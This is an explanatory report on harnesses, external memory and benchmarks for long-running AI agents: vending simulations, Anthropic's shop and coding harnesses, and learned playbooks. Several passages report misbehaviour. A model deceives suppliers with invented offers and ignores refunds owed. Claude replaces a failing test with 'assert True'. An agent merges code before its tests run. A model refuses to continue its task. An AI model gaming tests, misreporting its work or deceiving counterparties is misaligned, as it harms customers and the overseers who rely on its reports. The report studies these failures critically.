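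The agent starts with $500 and pays a $2 daily fee. It searches for wholesalers, orders by email, and gets an email a few days later when the goods reach its storage. It instructs a subagent that has the tools for physical jobs, such as filling the machine and collecting cash. GPT-4o writes the suppliers' replies, and a formula calculates each day's sales from prices, the range of products, the weekday, the season and the weather. A run ends after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent can't pay the fee for ten days in a row.

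Each model call receives the last 30,000 tokens of the run's history. Older text drops out and, unlike in MemGPT, no running summary replaces it. To keep a fact for longer, the model has to save it in one of three external stores: a scratchpad for free text, a key-value store that files an item, such as a supplier's email address, under a name, or a vector database like Auto-GPT's. None has a size limit. The model can read, write and delete entries, but a saved note helps only if the model later requests it.

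The agent's score is its final net worth, which counts cash, money still in the machine, and unsold goods at wholesale price. An agent can therefore score well by piling up stock. In the best run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept ordering new products when it could have refilled the machine from storage. Only one of the ten runs by the top two models, Sonnet and OpenAI's o3-mini, ended with more than the original $500 in cash. That was a different Sonnet run.

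### Five runs of the same model

Backlund and Petersson ran each model five times. They also had one person with no prior knowledge of the task do it for five hours through a chat interface.

| Agent | Mean net worth | Worst run | Average day sales stopped | Average day window filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 | 51 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 | 52 |
| Human (one run) | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of run) | n/a |
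| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 | 33 |
| GPT-4o mini | $582 | $421 | 71 | 57 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 | 32 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 | 50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Pro | $274 | $274 | 25 | 111 |

Sonnet's average of $2,218 doesn't represent any of its five runs well. Three runs made money, and two ended below the starting $500. The three profitable runs must have averaged about $3,370, four times the human's result. In the worst run, Sonnet sold nothing.

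In good runs, Sonnet followed much the same routine every day. It checked its balance, wrote up the day's results, reordered when stock ran low, and asked the subagent what it had actually done. Other models generally gave the subagent a job and didn't follow up. For long stretches, o3-mini did nothing but skip to the next day.

A single human run can't show how much people's results would vary. The participant thought bankruptcy was very unlikely in any number of attempts. That is plausible for a task this simple, but it is one person's estimate.

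### Larger windows and full windows

Backlund and Petersson gave GPT-4o mini windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens. The agents with larger windows did worse, although a larger window should help if agents fail because they forget. The agents with the smallest window did not compensate by using their notes noticeably more. Models often perform worse on longer inputs, which may explain the result. But there were few runs per setting and results varied widely between runs (only two of GPT-4o mini's five standard runs made money), so the order could also be luck.

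Backlund and Petersson then checked whether agents stopped selling at about the time their windows filled. Across nine models, the correlation between the two dates was only 0.167. Sonnet kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. They reasonably conclude that a growing input can't be the whole explanation, since the input stops growing once the window is full.

Their abstract goes further and suggests that the breakdowns do not stem from memory limits. That doesn't follow, because agents start forgetting once the window is full and each new message pushes out an old one. For seven of the nine models, sales stopped on average after the window had filled. An agent could fail weeks later because it needed a fact that had dropped out and that it had never saved or never looked up. Testing this would mean going through individual failures and checking whether the fact the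 agent needed was still in the window.

The notes had little visible effect. Sonnet wrote a long summary each day covering sales, stock and whether the day had gone well, but never retrieved any of it. Writing the summary may still have helped, because the text stayed in the context window for a while and could serve as a kind of reasoning. The human used the scratchpad for suppliers' email addresses and account numbers. Backlund and Petersson did not run the agents without the memory stores, so their results can't show how much the memory stores helped.

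### From a delivery date to the FBI

Most collapses began when the model treated an order as delivered on the morning of the expected delivery date in the supplier's confirmation, although the goods might not arrive until later that day. It told the subagent to fill the machine, and the subagent reported an error because the goods weren't in storage. Waiting a few hours would have solved the problem.

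In Sonnet's shortest run, about 18 simulated days, the model treated the error as a system failure. It also wrongly assumed that the business would fail after ten days without sales, when the real condition was ten days of unpaid fees. By message 190 it was searching for emergency contacts, and at message 245 it emailed a notice that the business was closing. The simulation had no way to close the business, so the $2 fee continued. At message 311 the model complained of unauthorized charges, and at message 359 it reported them to the FBI as a cybercrime.

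Whenever the model replied without using a tool, the harness sent the same sentence telling it to continue its mission. At message 391 the model refused and wrote that the business was dead, although $476 remained. It then wrote an imitation crime database entry, and after that declared the business physically impossible. The exchange continued until message 1,076, when the model's reply was empty.

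The paper includes the emails and replies from this run but none of the notes. If Sonnet kept its usual daily summary, the notes probably repeated the error, since Sonnet would have written them from the same misreading. But it could have checked what was in storage with one tool call, and the harness sent an email whenever goods arrived. Meanwhile, the context window was filling up with Sonnet's own announcements of disaster. This resembles the self-conditioning that Sinha and colleagues measured, in which errors in the transcript lead to more errors, though nobody has tested whether self-conditioning caused this collapse.

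Gemini 2.0 Flash had a similar breakdown and recovered. At message 245 it declared the business a failure. More than 750 messages later, it reread an old delivery email and noticed that the date was after its failed attempt to fill the machine. It tried again and made some sales. The record that helped it recover was a dated email that it had not written.

Ordinary code could have prevented some of these failures. A harness that tracked each order as "in transit" or "delivered" could have rejected the early restocking request with an explanation. In its worst run, o3-mini spent about 1,300 messages typing out that it was going to use a tool without ever producing a valid tool call. The harness could have replied with an example of the correct format instead of repeating its fixed prompt.

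### A refrigerator in San Francisco

In *Project Vend*, Anthropic's joint experiment with Andon Labs, an agent ran a real shop in a San Francisco office for about a month in the spring of 2025. The shop had a small refrigerator, some baskets and an iPad for checkout. The agent was Claude Sonnet 3.7, which the staff nicknamed Claudius. It chose the products, set the prices and dealt with customers on Slack. People from Andon Labs stocked the shelves and, without the agent knowing, acted as its wholesaler.

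The full history would not fit in the context window, so the harness included tools for keeping notes, for example on balances and expected cash flow. The shop still lost money. Anthropic published the losses only as a chart, and the steepest drop came from a large purchase of tungsten cubes, which customers had started ordering as a joke. The agent quoted prices without looking up what the cubes cost, and it priced them below cost. For a time it also directed payments to an account that didn't exist. It passed up an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that sells online for $15.

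Customers also talked the agent into many discounts. When an employee pointed out that nearly all the customers worked for Anthropic and so qualified for the employee discount, the agent announced a plan to stop offering discount codes. Within days it was offering them again. Anthropic named learning and memory as substantial problems in this phase, but didn't report whether the agent had saved the decision and failed to look it up, or had never saved it.

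The notes could also include events that never happened. On March 31, the agent described a conversation with a nonexistent Andon Labs employee named Sarah, and the next morning it offered to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer. Its notes then described a meeting, which never took place, in which Anthropic's security staff told the agent that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fool's joke. The agent repeated this explanation to employees and went back to normal work. The invented entry may have helped end the episode, but any later call that retrieved it would have received false information as part of the shop's records.

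### New records, new rules and a new model

The shop did much better in its second phase, which Anthropic's *Project Vend* described in December 2025. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared by the end. Anthropic and Andon Labs had changed both the model and the harness.

| Change | Part changed | Reported effect |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.0, later 4.5, in place of 3.7 | Model | No separate measurement |
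| Database of customers, suppliers and orders | Records | No separate measurement |
| Purchase cost always visible in the inventory | Records | Meant to reduce sales at a loss |
| Payment links that let the agent collect money before ordering | Tools | Lower risk of unpaid orders |
| Prompt to research price and delivery time before quoting | Procedure | Higher prices, longer but more realistic waits |
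| A "CEO" agent named Seymour Cash | Supervision | About 80% fewer discounts, but more refunds and store credits |
| A separate agent for custom merchandise | Division of work | Many profitable products |

Anthropic says the required research was one of the changes with the most impact. In the first phase, the agent could have looked up a cube's cost but usually didn't. The new procedure prompted it to check before quoting a price, and the inventory system displayed the cost of goods already in stock. Both put the relevant fact into the context window when the agent needed it, whereas with a scratchpad the model has to remember that there is something to look up.

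The supervisor was less useful. Discounts fell and the number of free items halved, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and those gave up the revenue entirely. Seymour Cash turned down more than 100 requests for lenient treatment of customers but approved about eight times as many. Some of its reports contained arithmetic errors. One gave a revenue target of $15,000 and revenue so far of $2,649.20, then put the remaining gap at $12,287.25, which is $63.55 too low. The two agents sometimes exchanged messages all night about "eternal transcendence." Anthropic found that the agents, which ran on the same underlying model, shared many blind spots, and it suggests that the shop may have become profitable despite the supervisor.

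None of this shows how much of the improvement came from the harness. Anthropic kept altering the setup and did not report testing the old model with the new tools or the new model with the old ones. The shop also expanded to New York and London, Andon Labs bought a laser engraver that made the metal cubes cheaper to customize, and employees grew tired of pestering the agent for discounts. The main evidence for the harness is that particular changes addressed particular errors, such as quoting a price without knowing the cost.

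Better bookkeeping wouldn't catch most of the remaining errors. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January, until an employee told them about a 1958 US law against onion futures. When an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a guard for $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. It also accepted one person's unsupported claim about how a department had voted on a name for the CEO, and ended up announcing that an employee named Mihir was the actual CEO.

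Anthropic then let reporters at the *Wall Street Journal* try to break the system, and they persuaded the shop into losing money even though it had an accurate record of costs. According to Futurism's *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, the agents started with $1,000, ordered a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin.

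By August 2025, Andon Labs had installed seven vending machines, with total sales of more than $14,000 (Andon Labs, *Safety Report August 2025*, 2025). It has also extended the experiment to real cafés, stores and radio stations (Petersson, *Vending-Bench*, talk, 2026).

Anthropic later ran a separate trading experiment, Project Deal, in which agents bought and sold belongings for 69 employees in a marketplace. Mint's *Anthropic secretly created a Claude-powered marketplace where AI agents bought and sold* reports that agents running on Claude Opus 4.5 closed more deals on average, at better prices, than those running on the smaller, weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. Both models traded in the same marketplace, so this is better evidence that the choice of model affects results than anything the shop produced.

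### Higher scores and the spread behind them

In the second version of the simulation, described in Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, agents run the business for a full simulated year and deal with dishonest suppliers, failed deliveries and customers demanding refunds. The score is the money in the account at the end, so unsold stock no longer counts. Because of these changes, the new scores can't be compared directly with the 2025 scores.

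Claude Opus 4.6 averaged $8,017.59 on this version in early 2026, beating Gemini 3 Pro's record of $5,478.16, according to *Claude Opus 4.6 Reasons More Over Harder Problems*. By July, Claude Opus 5 had raised the record to $11,182, Inc. Russia reported. That is less than a fifth of the roughly $63,000 that Andon Labs estimates a good human strategy could earn.

Newer models did not always do better. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) calls Opus 4.8 a step back in performance. Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* (June 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 scored below the older Opus 4.7 at every level of reasoning effort. More reasoning didn't reliably help either. Opus 4.8 improved sharply when Andon Labs lowered its reasoning effort from the maximum to "high."

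Models with higher average results have not clearly varied less between runs. In the original test, the gap between the average and the worst run was $1,742 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, $538 for o3-mini and $70 for GPT-4o. The best model had the widest gap, partly because a run that fails early loses only some daily fees, while a successful one can keep earning. Fable 5, by contrast, had roughly similar results in every run, but they were well below Opus 4.7's.

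The headline scores for 2026 are each an average of five runs, so they don't show how reliably an agent performs from one run to the next. Opus 5 could have earned nothing in one run and still averaged $11,182 if the other four had averaged about $13,980. A business owner gets only one run, so the worst result matters at least as much as the average.

The final balance also doesn't show how the agent earned the money. Inc. Russia reports that Opus 5 invented cheaper offers from rival suppliers to push prices down, and ignored messages from customers who were owed refunds. A harness that checked only the balance would have counted each unpaid refund as a success. The models knew they were in a simulation, and the researchers caution that the test offers isolated observations rather than a firm basis for comparing models.

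*AutoVend* (2026), a newer benchmark, compares agents with a conventional inventory program that follows fixed rules, a comparison Vending-Bench lacked. The agents manage a network of vending machines with a shared warehouse, and every restocking trip costs money. Four of the five agents did worse than the program.

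## Programs written over many sessions by coding agents

A shop agent's notes can stop matching what is on the shelves. A coding agent has a better record to work from, because the program is stored in files that a later model call can open and run. But a large program may not fit in one context window, and the work of writing it won't. A group of Claude agents produced 140 million tokens of output while writing a 100,000-line C compiler in early 2026. Developers therefore divide such jobs into sessions. Each session is a series of model calls with its own context window, and information from one session has to reach the next through files.

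The code shows what the program does now, but not which features are still missing, what a half-written function was for, or which fixes have already failed. Without a good external memory, the agent has to work these things out again in each session and may get them wrong. The most detailed accounts of harnesses for this kind of work come from Anthropic, which sells the models those harnesses use, and the accounts contain few measurements.

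### More than 200 failing features

Anthropic's *Effective harnesses for long-running agents* (2025) compares coding over many sessions to a software project whose engineers work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. Given only a short request to build a clone of the claude.ai chat website, even Claude Opus 4.5 tended to fail in one of two ways. Sometimes it tried to write the whole site at once and ran out of context partway through a feature. In the next session, the agent had to guess what had happened and spent much of its time getting the basic site to work again. Later in a project, the agent might see that several features existed and report that the job was done. The harness already used compaction, which replaces older parts of the transcript with a summary, but the summaries didn't always contain clear instructions for the next session.

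Anthropic's solution was to give the first session a different prompt. That session expands the request into a list of more than 200 features, such as opening a new chat, typing a question and seeing a reply. Each entry includes steps for testing the feature and starts out marked as failing. The session also writes a progress file and a script that starts the site, and it sets up git, a program that stores successive versions of the files and can restore any of them.

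In every later session, the agent first reads the progress file, the git history and the feature list. It starts the site and checks that basic functions still work, so that it can repair any damage before adding new code. It then picks the most important failing feature, implements it, tests it in a browser and marks it as passing. It saves the code in git with a description of the change and updates the progress file.

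| Failure | Part of the harness meant to stop it |
|---|---|
| A session tries to build everything at once | Instruction to work on one feature at a time |
| A session reports the project finished too early | List in which every feature starts as failing |
| A session leaves bugs or unexplained changes behind | Progress file, git history and a basic test at the start |
| A session marks a feature as done before it works | Browser test before the mark changes |
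| A session spends its time working out how to run the site | Start-up script |

Before Anthropic added browser testing, the agent often ran smaller tests on parts of the code and missed that a feature didn't work for a user. The company reports that browser testing improved performance dramatically but gives no figures. The browser tool couldn't show the agent the browser's built-in pop-up alerts, and features that relied on those alerts tended to have more bugs.

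A weakness of this design is that the session that writes a feature also decides whether it passes. The prompt strongly forbade removing or editing tests, and Anthropic stored the list in JSON, a structured data format, because the model was less likely to overwrite JSON than ordinary text. A few lines of code could have enforced the rule by rejecting any change to the list except to the pass marks, but those marks would still have depended on the model's judgment of its own work.

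### A builder and a separate critic

Coding agents often judge their own work too generously. In *Harness design for long-running application development*, Rajasekaran (2026) reports that agents at Anthropic confidently praised their own work even when a person would have found it mediocre. Rajasekaran therefore assigned planning, building and checking to separate agents.

The planner turns a request of one to four sentences into a description of the whole product. It leaves out most technical details, because a mistake in them would carry over into everything built on them. The generator writes the program one feature at a time. The evaluator then opens the running program in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and grades its functionality, visual design, code quality and depth. If any grade falls below a set threshold, the generator gets a report and must fix the problems.

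Before the generator writes any code for a feature, it proposes what to build and how to test it. The evaluator reviews the proposal, and the two agents exchange files until they agree on what counts as done. For the level editor of a game-making program, they agreed on 27 criteria. One was that dragging the mouse with the fill tool should fill a rectangle with tiles. When the evaluator tried it, the tool placed tiles only where the drag began and ended. The evaluator also found that the server misread the word "reorder" in a request as the number of an animation frame. The program's unit tests had not caught that bug, according to *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours Without Losing the Plot*, a talk by two Anthropic employees (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026).

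In early runs, a separate evaluator was too lenient. It found real faults, but then decided they were minor and approved the work. It also tended to test only the obvious cases. Over several rounds, Rajasekaran read its logs, looked for verdicts that a person would have disagreed with, and revised the prompt to correct them. In earlier experiments on visual design, the evaluator had also received sample designs with detailed scores. Making a separate evaluator skeptical was much easier than making the generator critical of its own work.

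This calibration brings the evaluator closer to one person's judgment. The tuned evaluator still missed small layout faults and some bugs in features that took several clicks to reach. Rajasekaran doesn't report how often the final version still approved a broken feature, and that rate limits how much anyone can trust the work such a loop accepts.

Rajasekaran compared the harness with a single agent running the same model, Claude Opus 4.5. Both received a one-sentence request for a program to make retro video games.

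| | Single agent | Planner, generator and evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 20 minutes | 6 hours |
| Cost | $9 | $200 |
| Result in play mode | Characters appeared but did not respond to the keys | A playable game with some faults |

The planner had expanded the request to 16 features, including sound effects and animation. In the resulting game, the player's character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump over blocked the way. But the game's main function worked, which it hadn't in the single agent's version.

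The comparison used the same model on both sides, but with only one run of each, and the harness cost 22 times as much as the single agent. The same $200 would have paid for 22 attempts by the single agent, or for a much longer attempt with instructions to play the game and fix whatever didn't work. Without such a comparison, it is hard to know how much of the improvement came from separating the roles and how much from doing more work.

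### Parts that became dead weight

In an earlier Anthropic harness, Claude Sonnet 4.5 began wrapping up unfinished work as it approached what it took to be the limit of its context window, a behavior developers call "context anxiety." Compaction didn't solve the problem, because it shortened the history but continued the same session. The developers added context resets, in which the harness clears the window and starts a new session from a handoff file. The resets worked, but they took extra time and tokens, and the handoff file had to contain everything the next session needed.

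With Opus 4.5, the habit largely disappeared. Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* calls the resets "dead weight" on that model. (In the talk, Prabaker dates the change one model later, to Opus 4.6.)

Rajasekaran also tried to simplify the three-agent harness. A drastic cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had mattered, so Rajasekaran began removing one part at a time. Opus 4.6 came out during this work, which gave another reason to simplify. Dividing the work into single features was no longer necessary, since the new model worked coherently for more than two hours without it. The evaluator could wait until the end of a build instead of checking every feature separately. Rajasekaran kept the planner because without it the generator started coding right away and produced a program with fewer features.

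The simplified harness built a music production program in 3 hours and 50 minutes for $124.70. The evaluator's three checks cost $10.39, and the rebuilding after the first two cost another $42.77. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed its appearance but recorded nothing. The model could not hear the program's output, and Prabaker and Wilson report that the music was poor.

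Rajasekaran argues that every part of a harness reflects an assumption about what the model can't do on its own. That assumption may be wrong from the start, or a new model may make it obsolete. The evaluator, for example, is worth using only on tasks the model can't do reliably without it. Rajasekaran expects better models to make harder tasks possible, and those tasks will need new harness parts, so developers will have to keep revising their harnesses. The evidence for dropping particular parts is thin, since Rajasekaran gives no success rates with and without them.

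The argument also applies better to resets than to external memory. Resets compensated for a habit that a later model didn't have, but model calls still retain nothing, so external memory is still needed. Anthropic's newer service, Managed Agents, makes few assumptions about the rest of the harness but keeps a permanent log, outside the context window, of every event. The original text can still be retrieved after a summary has replaced it, as with MemGPT's outside store. If the harness crashes, a new copy can read the log and continue from the last event.

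### Sixteen agents and one compiler

The largest of Anthropic's published projects used a simpler harness and much better tests. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* (Carlini, February 2026) describes how 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a compiler, which translates source code into instructions for a processor. The goal was to compile the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system and one of the most demanding C programs.

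Each agent worked on its own copy of the code, and whenever a session ended, the harness started another. There was no orchestrator. To claim a task, an agent added a small text file with the task's name to a shared folder. If two agents claimed the same task, git blocked the second one, which had to choose another task. After finishing, an agent merged its changes with the other agents' and deleted the file. Agents also kept progress notes, and when they were stuck on a bug, they often listed the fixes that had failed. Some agents had permanent jobs, such as merging duplicate code or writing documentation.

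Carlini spent most of the effort on the tests, because agents will work toward whatever the tests measure. The tests printed only a few lines and saved the rest in log files, to avoid filling the context window. Since agents could spend hours running tests, Carlini added a quick option that ran 1% or 10% of them. Each agent got the same sample every time, so it could tell when it had broken something. The samples varied between agents, so together they covered the whole set.

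The agents could easily divide the work when there were hundreds of separate failing tests. But compiling the Linux kernel was a single huge test, and all 16 agents ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini got around this with a new test that compiled most of the kernel's files with GCC, an established compiler, and a random selection with the agents' compiler. If the kernel then failed, the fault involved the files the agents' compiler had compiled, and further runs could narrow it down. This let agents work on bugs in different files at the same time. The solution would be hard to copy elsewhere because most software projects have no finished, trusted version to compare with.

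The project took two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, and cost just under $20,000. According to Carlini, the compiler could build a working Linux 6.9 for three families of processors, as well as the database SQLite and the game Doom. It passed 99% of the tests in most compiler test suites. Opus 4.5 had already produced a compiler that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real project. Carlini doesn't say whether the harness was the same both times, so the change of model may not account for the whole improvement.

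The compiler also had limits. Its code for one stage of starting Linux on x86 processors was over 60 kilobytes, and the limit was 32, so GCC compiled that stage instead. Its assembler and linker, which turn a compiler's output into a finished program, were still buggy, so Anthropic's demonstration used GCC's. Toward the end, new features often broke old ones. Carlini added automatic checks to keep such changes out, but still lists the problem as one sign that the project had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities.

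### Right on the tests, wrong elsewhere

Anthropic published the compiler's code, so outsiders could test it on programs that the agents had not worked with. Within hours, someone reported that the example in the compiler's instructions, a program that prints "Hello world," failed on fresh installations of two common versions of Linux because the compiler looked for some standard files in the wrong place.

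*CCC vs GCC* (harshanu, 2026), a developer's test of the compiler a few days later, reports that it compiled all 2,844 C files in the Linux kernel without an error. Linking them produced 40,784 errors and no working kernel. Carlini's result may have differed because he used GCC's assembler and linker. The compiler also built a version of SQLite that gave correct results but took more than two hours to run a set of queries. The same queries took 10.3 seconds when SQLite was compiled by GCC with optimization turned off.

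One query took about 98% of those two hours and ran 158,000 times slower than with GCC. harshanu attributes this to inefficient instructions, which made each step about four times slower, and poor use of the processor's fast memory, which slowed it by another factor of two or three. Together, these would make the query at most about 12 times slower, however many steps it takes, so there must be another cause. The compiler's output isn't always this slow. In *Benchmarking Claude C Compiler*, Gnanasekaran found that a different program ran 12% faster than with unoptimized GCC, but 2.76 times slower than with optimized GCC.

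Wrong results are harder to notice than slow ones. Csmith and YARPGen generate random C programs to test whether a compiler translates them correctly. In an early test posted on the project's page, the compiler silently mistranslated 14 of 101 programs from Csmith and 5 of 101 from YARPGen. Regehr (2026), whose research group developed both tools, then looked for the causes. One bug concerned unsigned numbers, which cannot be negative. In C, the negative of an unsigned 8 wraps around to 4,294,967,288, but the compiler could treat it as −8. A test suite will miss this bug unless it includes a calculation where the difference matters.

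Regehr reduced each failure to a few lines and had Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, fix the bug. After 11 fixes, about 200,000 random programs from each tool turned up no more errors, so the remaining error rate on each tool's programs is probably below about 1 in 67,000. Codex had good feedback because each bug came with a short failing program and it could compare results with two reliable compilers.

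In *The Claude C Compiler*, Lattner (2026), who built the widely used compiler Clang, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion from reading the code. Lattner calls it a "competent textbook implementation" but thinks that several design choices served to pass tests and that the compiler won't generalize well beyond them. Regehr's experiment suggests that the problem was less severe, at least for the parts of C that the two tools cover, because a small set of repairs helped. But the bugs were basic ones that Regehr would not expect in a serious compiler, and test suites with a 99% pass rate had not led to their removal.

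A wrong program can also pass because the agent changes the test. *Respect the Spec*, by ezyang, describes a case in which Claude Sonnet could not get a test to pass and replaced its contents with "assert True," a statement that always succeeds. Tests can also leave out the program's main function. *Claude Tested Everything Except the One Thing That Mattered* (Meiklejohn, 2026) describes 154 tests written by Claude, none of which covered the core function of the site. The agent had also merged changes into the main version before their automatic tests had begun. The safeguard on merges didn't stop it because there was no test result yet. Keeping tests where the agent can't edit them would prevent it from rewriting them, and requiring a completed test run before every merge would prevent the early merges. Neither measure would add tests for a function that the test writer overlooked.

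### Code that gets harder to change

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026), an independent study, measures what happens when agents keep building on their own code. It has 36 programming problems whose requirements grow in three to eight stages. One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files. A later stage adds two more programming languages, and the last adds another three. A design that handles only Python will need a lot of rewriting that a more general design would avoid.

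At every stage, the agent gets the new requirements and the files it wrote before, but no transcript of earlier work. It never sees the tests. Each stage's tests include all those from earlier stages, so they also catch regressions, which are features that used to work and no longer do. Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models, mostly in harnesses built by the models' makers.

No agent got through every stage of any problem. The best model, GPT 5.5, passed all the tests at 14.8% of the 196 stages. An uncorrected early mistake can cause every later stage to fail, but even with the tests from earlier stages excluded, GPT 5.5 passed only 28.1% of stages. Across all models, the pass rate on the core requirements fell from 64.6% at the first stage to 35.5% at the last, while the cost per stage more than doubled. The agents' own code may not explain the whole decline, since later requirements may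 be harder. *SlopCodeBench* also cites EvoClaw, a benchmark in which agents build on their own code across 98 milestones and pass rates fell from 80% to 38%.

To measure the quality of the code, Orlanski and colleagues calculated how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complicated. They gave each function a weight:

weight = complexity × √(lines of code)

Complexity is the number of independent paths through a function, which grows with every "if" and loop. "Erosion" is the share of the total weight that belongs to functions with a complexity above 10. Suppose a program has five functions of 16 lines with a complexity of 4, and one function of 100 lines with a complexity of 20. The small functions have a weight of 16 each and the large one has a weight of 200, so erosion is 200/280, or 71%.

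The agents' code averaged 68%, and erosion rose during 77% of the runs. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 to 240 lines over eight stages, as the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for different options instead of writing one helper function. Carlini's agents had similar trouble with duplicate code.

By comparison, average erosion in 473 open-source Python projects was 34%, and it rose in only 53% of them. Agents' code was also 2.3 times as verbose, with more lines that were duplicated or needlessly wordy. The verbosity figure is less convincing because the researchers based their rules for wordy code partly on habits they had seen in agents. Both comparisons are also between small programs written from scratch and established projects, where a typical change may be much smaller than a whole new stage.

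The researchers also tried better prompts. For GPT 5.5, a list of bad habits to avoid cut average erosion from 49% to 21%, well below the human average. In most cases the code still got worse from stage to stage, but it started out better. The cleaner code didn't help GPT 5.5 pass more tests, and the number of stages it passed fell from 29 to 18. So over three to eight stages, there is no sign that tidier code made an agent's own work easier to extend. Any benefit might appear only in longer projects, or when a person has to take over the code. The experiments also included no models newer than GPT 5.5 and Opus 4.7, and they did not use the feature lists, progress files or separate evaluators of Anthropic's harnesses, so they can't show how much those would help.

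## Notes and harness code improved from an agent's own experience

A feature list and a progress file help a coding agent continue one project, but they are of little use in the next, where the agent may repeat a mistake it has already corrected. A model with fixed weights doesn't get better with practice, but its harness can save lessons from finished tasks and add them to the input for new ones. *Continual Learning Exam* (2026) counts this as learning, which it defines as a change from experience in the model's parameters, the information stored in the harness, or both.

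### The life of one note

ACE, which Zhang, Hu and colleagues introduced in *Agentic Context Engineering* (2025), stores lessons in an itemized list called a playbook. Its Generator attempts a task, its Reflector looks for lessons in the transcript, and its Curator decides what to add to the playbook. In the main experiments, all three roles used DeepSeek-V3.1, so no knowledge from a stronger model could enter the playbook.

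One of the tests was AppWorld, which simulates everyday apps, such as those for email, payments and music. The agent does its tasks by writing short programs that use the apps. In an example from ACE's prompts, the task is to find how much money the user has sent to roommates since January 1. The Generator searches the payment descriptions for words such as "rent" and "utilities" and gets 79, but the correct total is 1,068.

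The Reflector receives the transcript and the test result, and traces the error to the agent's use of the wrong source. The phone app's contact list reliably shows who is a roommate, but payment descriptions don't. The Curator then writes a note telling the agent to always identify people from the phone app's contacts and never guess from payment descriptions. Ordinary code gives the note an identifier and two counters, for how often it has helped and how often it has done harm, and adds it to the playbook.

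Suppose the next task is to split an internet bill among roommates. The harness puts the whole playbook into the Generator's input, so the model should now start with the contact list. The Generator also reports which notes were useful or misleading. The Reflector tags them as helpful, harmful or neutral, and the code updates the counters. If the Curator later adds a nearly identical note, the code detects this by comparing the notes' embeddings and merges the two. It can also remove notes with a harmful record. Otherwise, a note's wording stays as the Curator wrote it.

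### Learning without the answers

Zhang and colleagues built playbooks in two ways. Offline, the agent practiced on training tasks, and the playbook was complete before the test. Online, the agent added notes after each task during the test. The Reflector sometimes had the correct answers and sometimes did not. The table shows success rates in percent. Formula consists of financial calculations, and in FiNER the model labels numbers in company filings with one of 139 types.

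| Test | No playbook | Offline, with answers | Offline, without answers | Online, with answers | Online, without answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld (average of four measures) | 42.4 | 59.4 | 57.2 | n/a | 59.5 |
| Formula | 67.5 | 85.5 | 83.0 | 76.5 | 78.5 |
| FiNER | 70.7 | 78.3 | 71.1 | 76.7 | 67.3 |

The answers made little difference on AppWorld, where a program crash or an app's error message gives the Reflector evidence of a mistake. In FiNER, a wrong label looks like a right one, and without the answers the playbook was almost useless offline and harmful online. Huang, Chen and colleagues found the same limit in 2023, when models tried to correct their reasoning without outside information. A bad correction can do more damage in ACE because it stays in the playbook and affects later tasks.

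### What a full rewrite throws away

Some earlier systems had the model rewrite all its notes after every task. Zhang and colleagues tested one of these systems, Dynamic Cheatsheet, on AppWorld. After 60 steps, its notes had grown to 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite shrank the notes to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% the agent scored without any notes.

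Models tend to shorten a long text when they rewrite it, and anything they leave out is lost because the new version replaces the old one. If a detail has a 98% chance of surviving each rewrite, it has only a 30% chance of surviving 60 of them. ACE avoids this because the Curator writes only the new note and the code keeps the existing notes unchanged. When Zhang and colleagues removed this feature, ACE's task success on AppWorld's standard test set dropped from 76.2% to 67.3%, not far above the 63.7% without a playbook.

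Adding notes one at a time doesn't always solve the problem. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) reports a test on a stream of tasks. An agent that rewrote its notes in place scored 43.2%, one that only appended notes scored 50.0%, and one that used the raw transcripts without notes scored 76.6%. Most of the loss therefore came from turning transcripts into lessons. The models grouped unrelated episodes together and drew lessons that were too general. In the clearest case, the agent got worse at the problems its notes were based on.

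### Lessons from failed attempts

*ReasoningBank* (Ouyang, Yan and colleagues, 2025), from a team at Google and two universities, stores broader strategies than ACE does. Each note has a title, a one-sentence description and a few lines of advice. For a new task, the harness retrieves only the notes from the most similar earlier tasks. No correct answers are available, so a model call judges whether each attempt succeeded. Another call draws lessons from each attempt, with different instructions for successes and failures.

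On WebArena's website tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 40.5% of the time without memory and 48.8% with ReasoningBank, which supplies lessons from past attempts. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's success rate rose from 41.7% to 46.3%. Synapse, which supplies past transcripts instead of lessons, raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's rate only to 42.1%.

Lessons from failures improved results further than lessons from successes alone. On WebArena's shopping tasks, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes and 49.7% with lessons from both. Agent Workflow Memory (AWM), which turns past runs into routines to follow, fell from 44.4% to 42.2% when it included failures, probably because a failed run can be a useful warning but is a bad routine to follow.

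The judge was right about only 72.7% of the attempts. In simulations, raising its accuracy to 90% changed the results very little. Perhaps a lesson such as a reminder to check every page of an order history can be sound even when the judge is wrong about the outcome.

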